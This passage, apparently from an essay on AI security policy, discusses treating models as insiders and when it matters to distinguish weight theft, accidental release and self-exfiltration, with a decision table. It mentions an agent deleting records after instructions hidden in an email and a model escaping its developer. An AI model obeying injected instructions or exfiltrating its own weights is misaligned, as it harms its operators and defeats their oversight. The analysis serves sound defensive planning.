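This works well for Nadella's main audience, companies that use models. A bank that runs an open-weight model has no secret weights to lose, but its agent could still delete records because of a misunderstanding or because an outsider hid instructions in an email. The same narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases, so the bank doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

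Treating a model as an insider works less well for a developer. The prospect of prison may deter an employee, but there is no equivalent for a model. Requiring two agents to approve a transfer may also add less protection than requiring two employees, who judge it separately, because agents running on the same model may share the same fault. Nadella's demand for a variety of models addresses that problem, though it goes beyond ordinary insider security. The insider view is also little help once a thief has the weights, because the developer's emergency brake does not work on the thief's machines.

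### When grouping changes the decision

An assessor can test any argument about "exfiltration", "escape" or "loss of weights" by replacing the general term with theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration in turn. If the recommendation makes equal sense for all three, grouping them is harmless.

A rule to cut off any large unexplained transfer works for all three risks, because the first step is the same whoever started the transfer. Exempting models weaker than the best free one does not work for all three, since a weak model can still do harm from inside the company.

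| Decision | Is grouping harmless? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an unexplained transfer | Yes | The cause can wait |
| Delete copies nobody needs | Yes | Fewer copies reduce all three risks |
| Require a report when weights leave | Yes, if the developer can add the cause later | The warning is useful before anyone knows who acted |
| Choose between two controls | No | Each control reduces the three risks by different amounts |
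| Infer safety from a clean record | No | Accidents usually become public, and thefts may not |
| Decide what to repair afterwards | No | A misaligned model needs retraining; a dishonest employee needs removing |
| Restrict open-weight release | No | Escape from a developer is poor evidence about misuse by the public |

How much the cause matters can change during a single incident. On the first day, a developer that finds its weights on an unknown server should shut down the relevant accounts, preserve its records and ask the server's owner for help, whatever the cause. A month later, it has to decide whether to call for a prosecution, correct its publishing process or stop using the model. If its report to the board still describes the weights only as "exfiltrated", the board has no basis for choosing.
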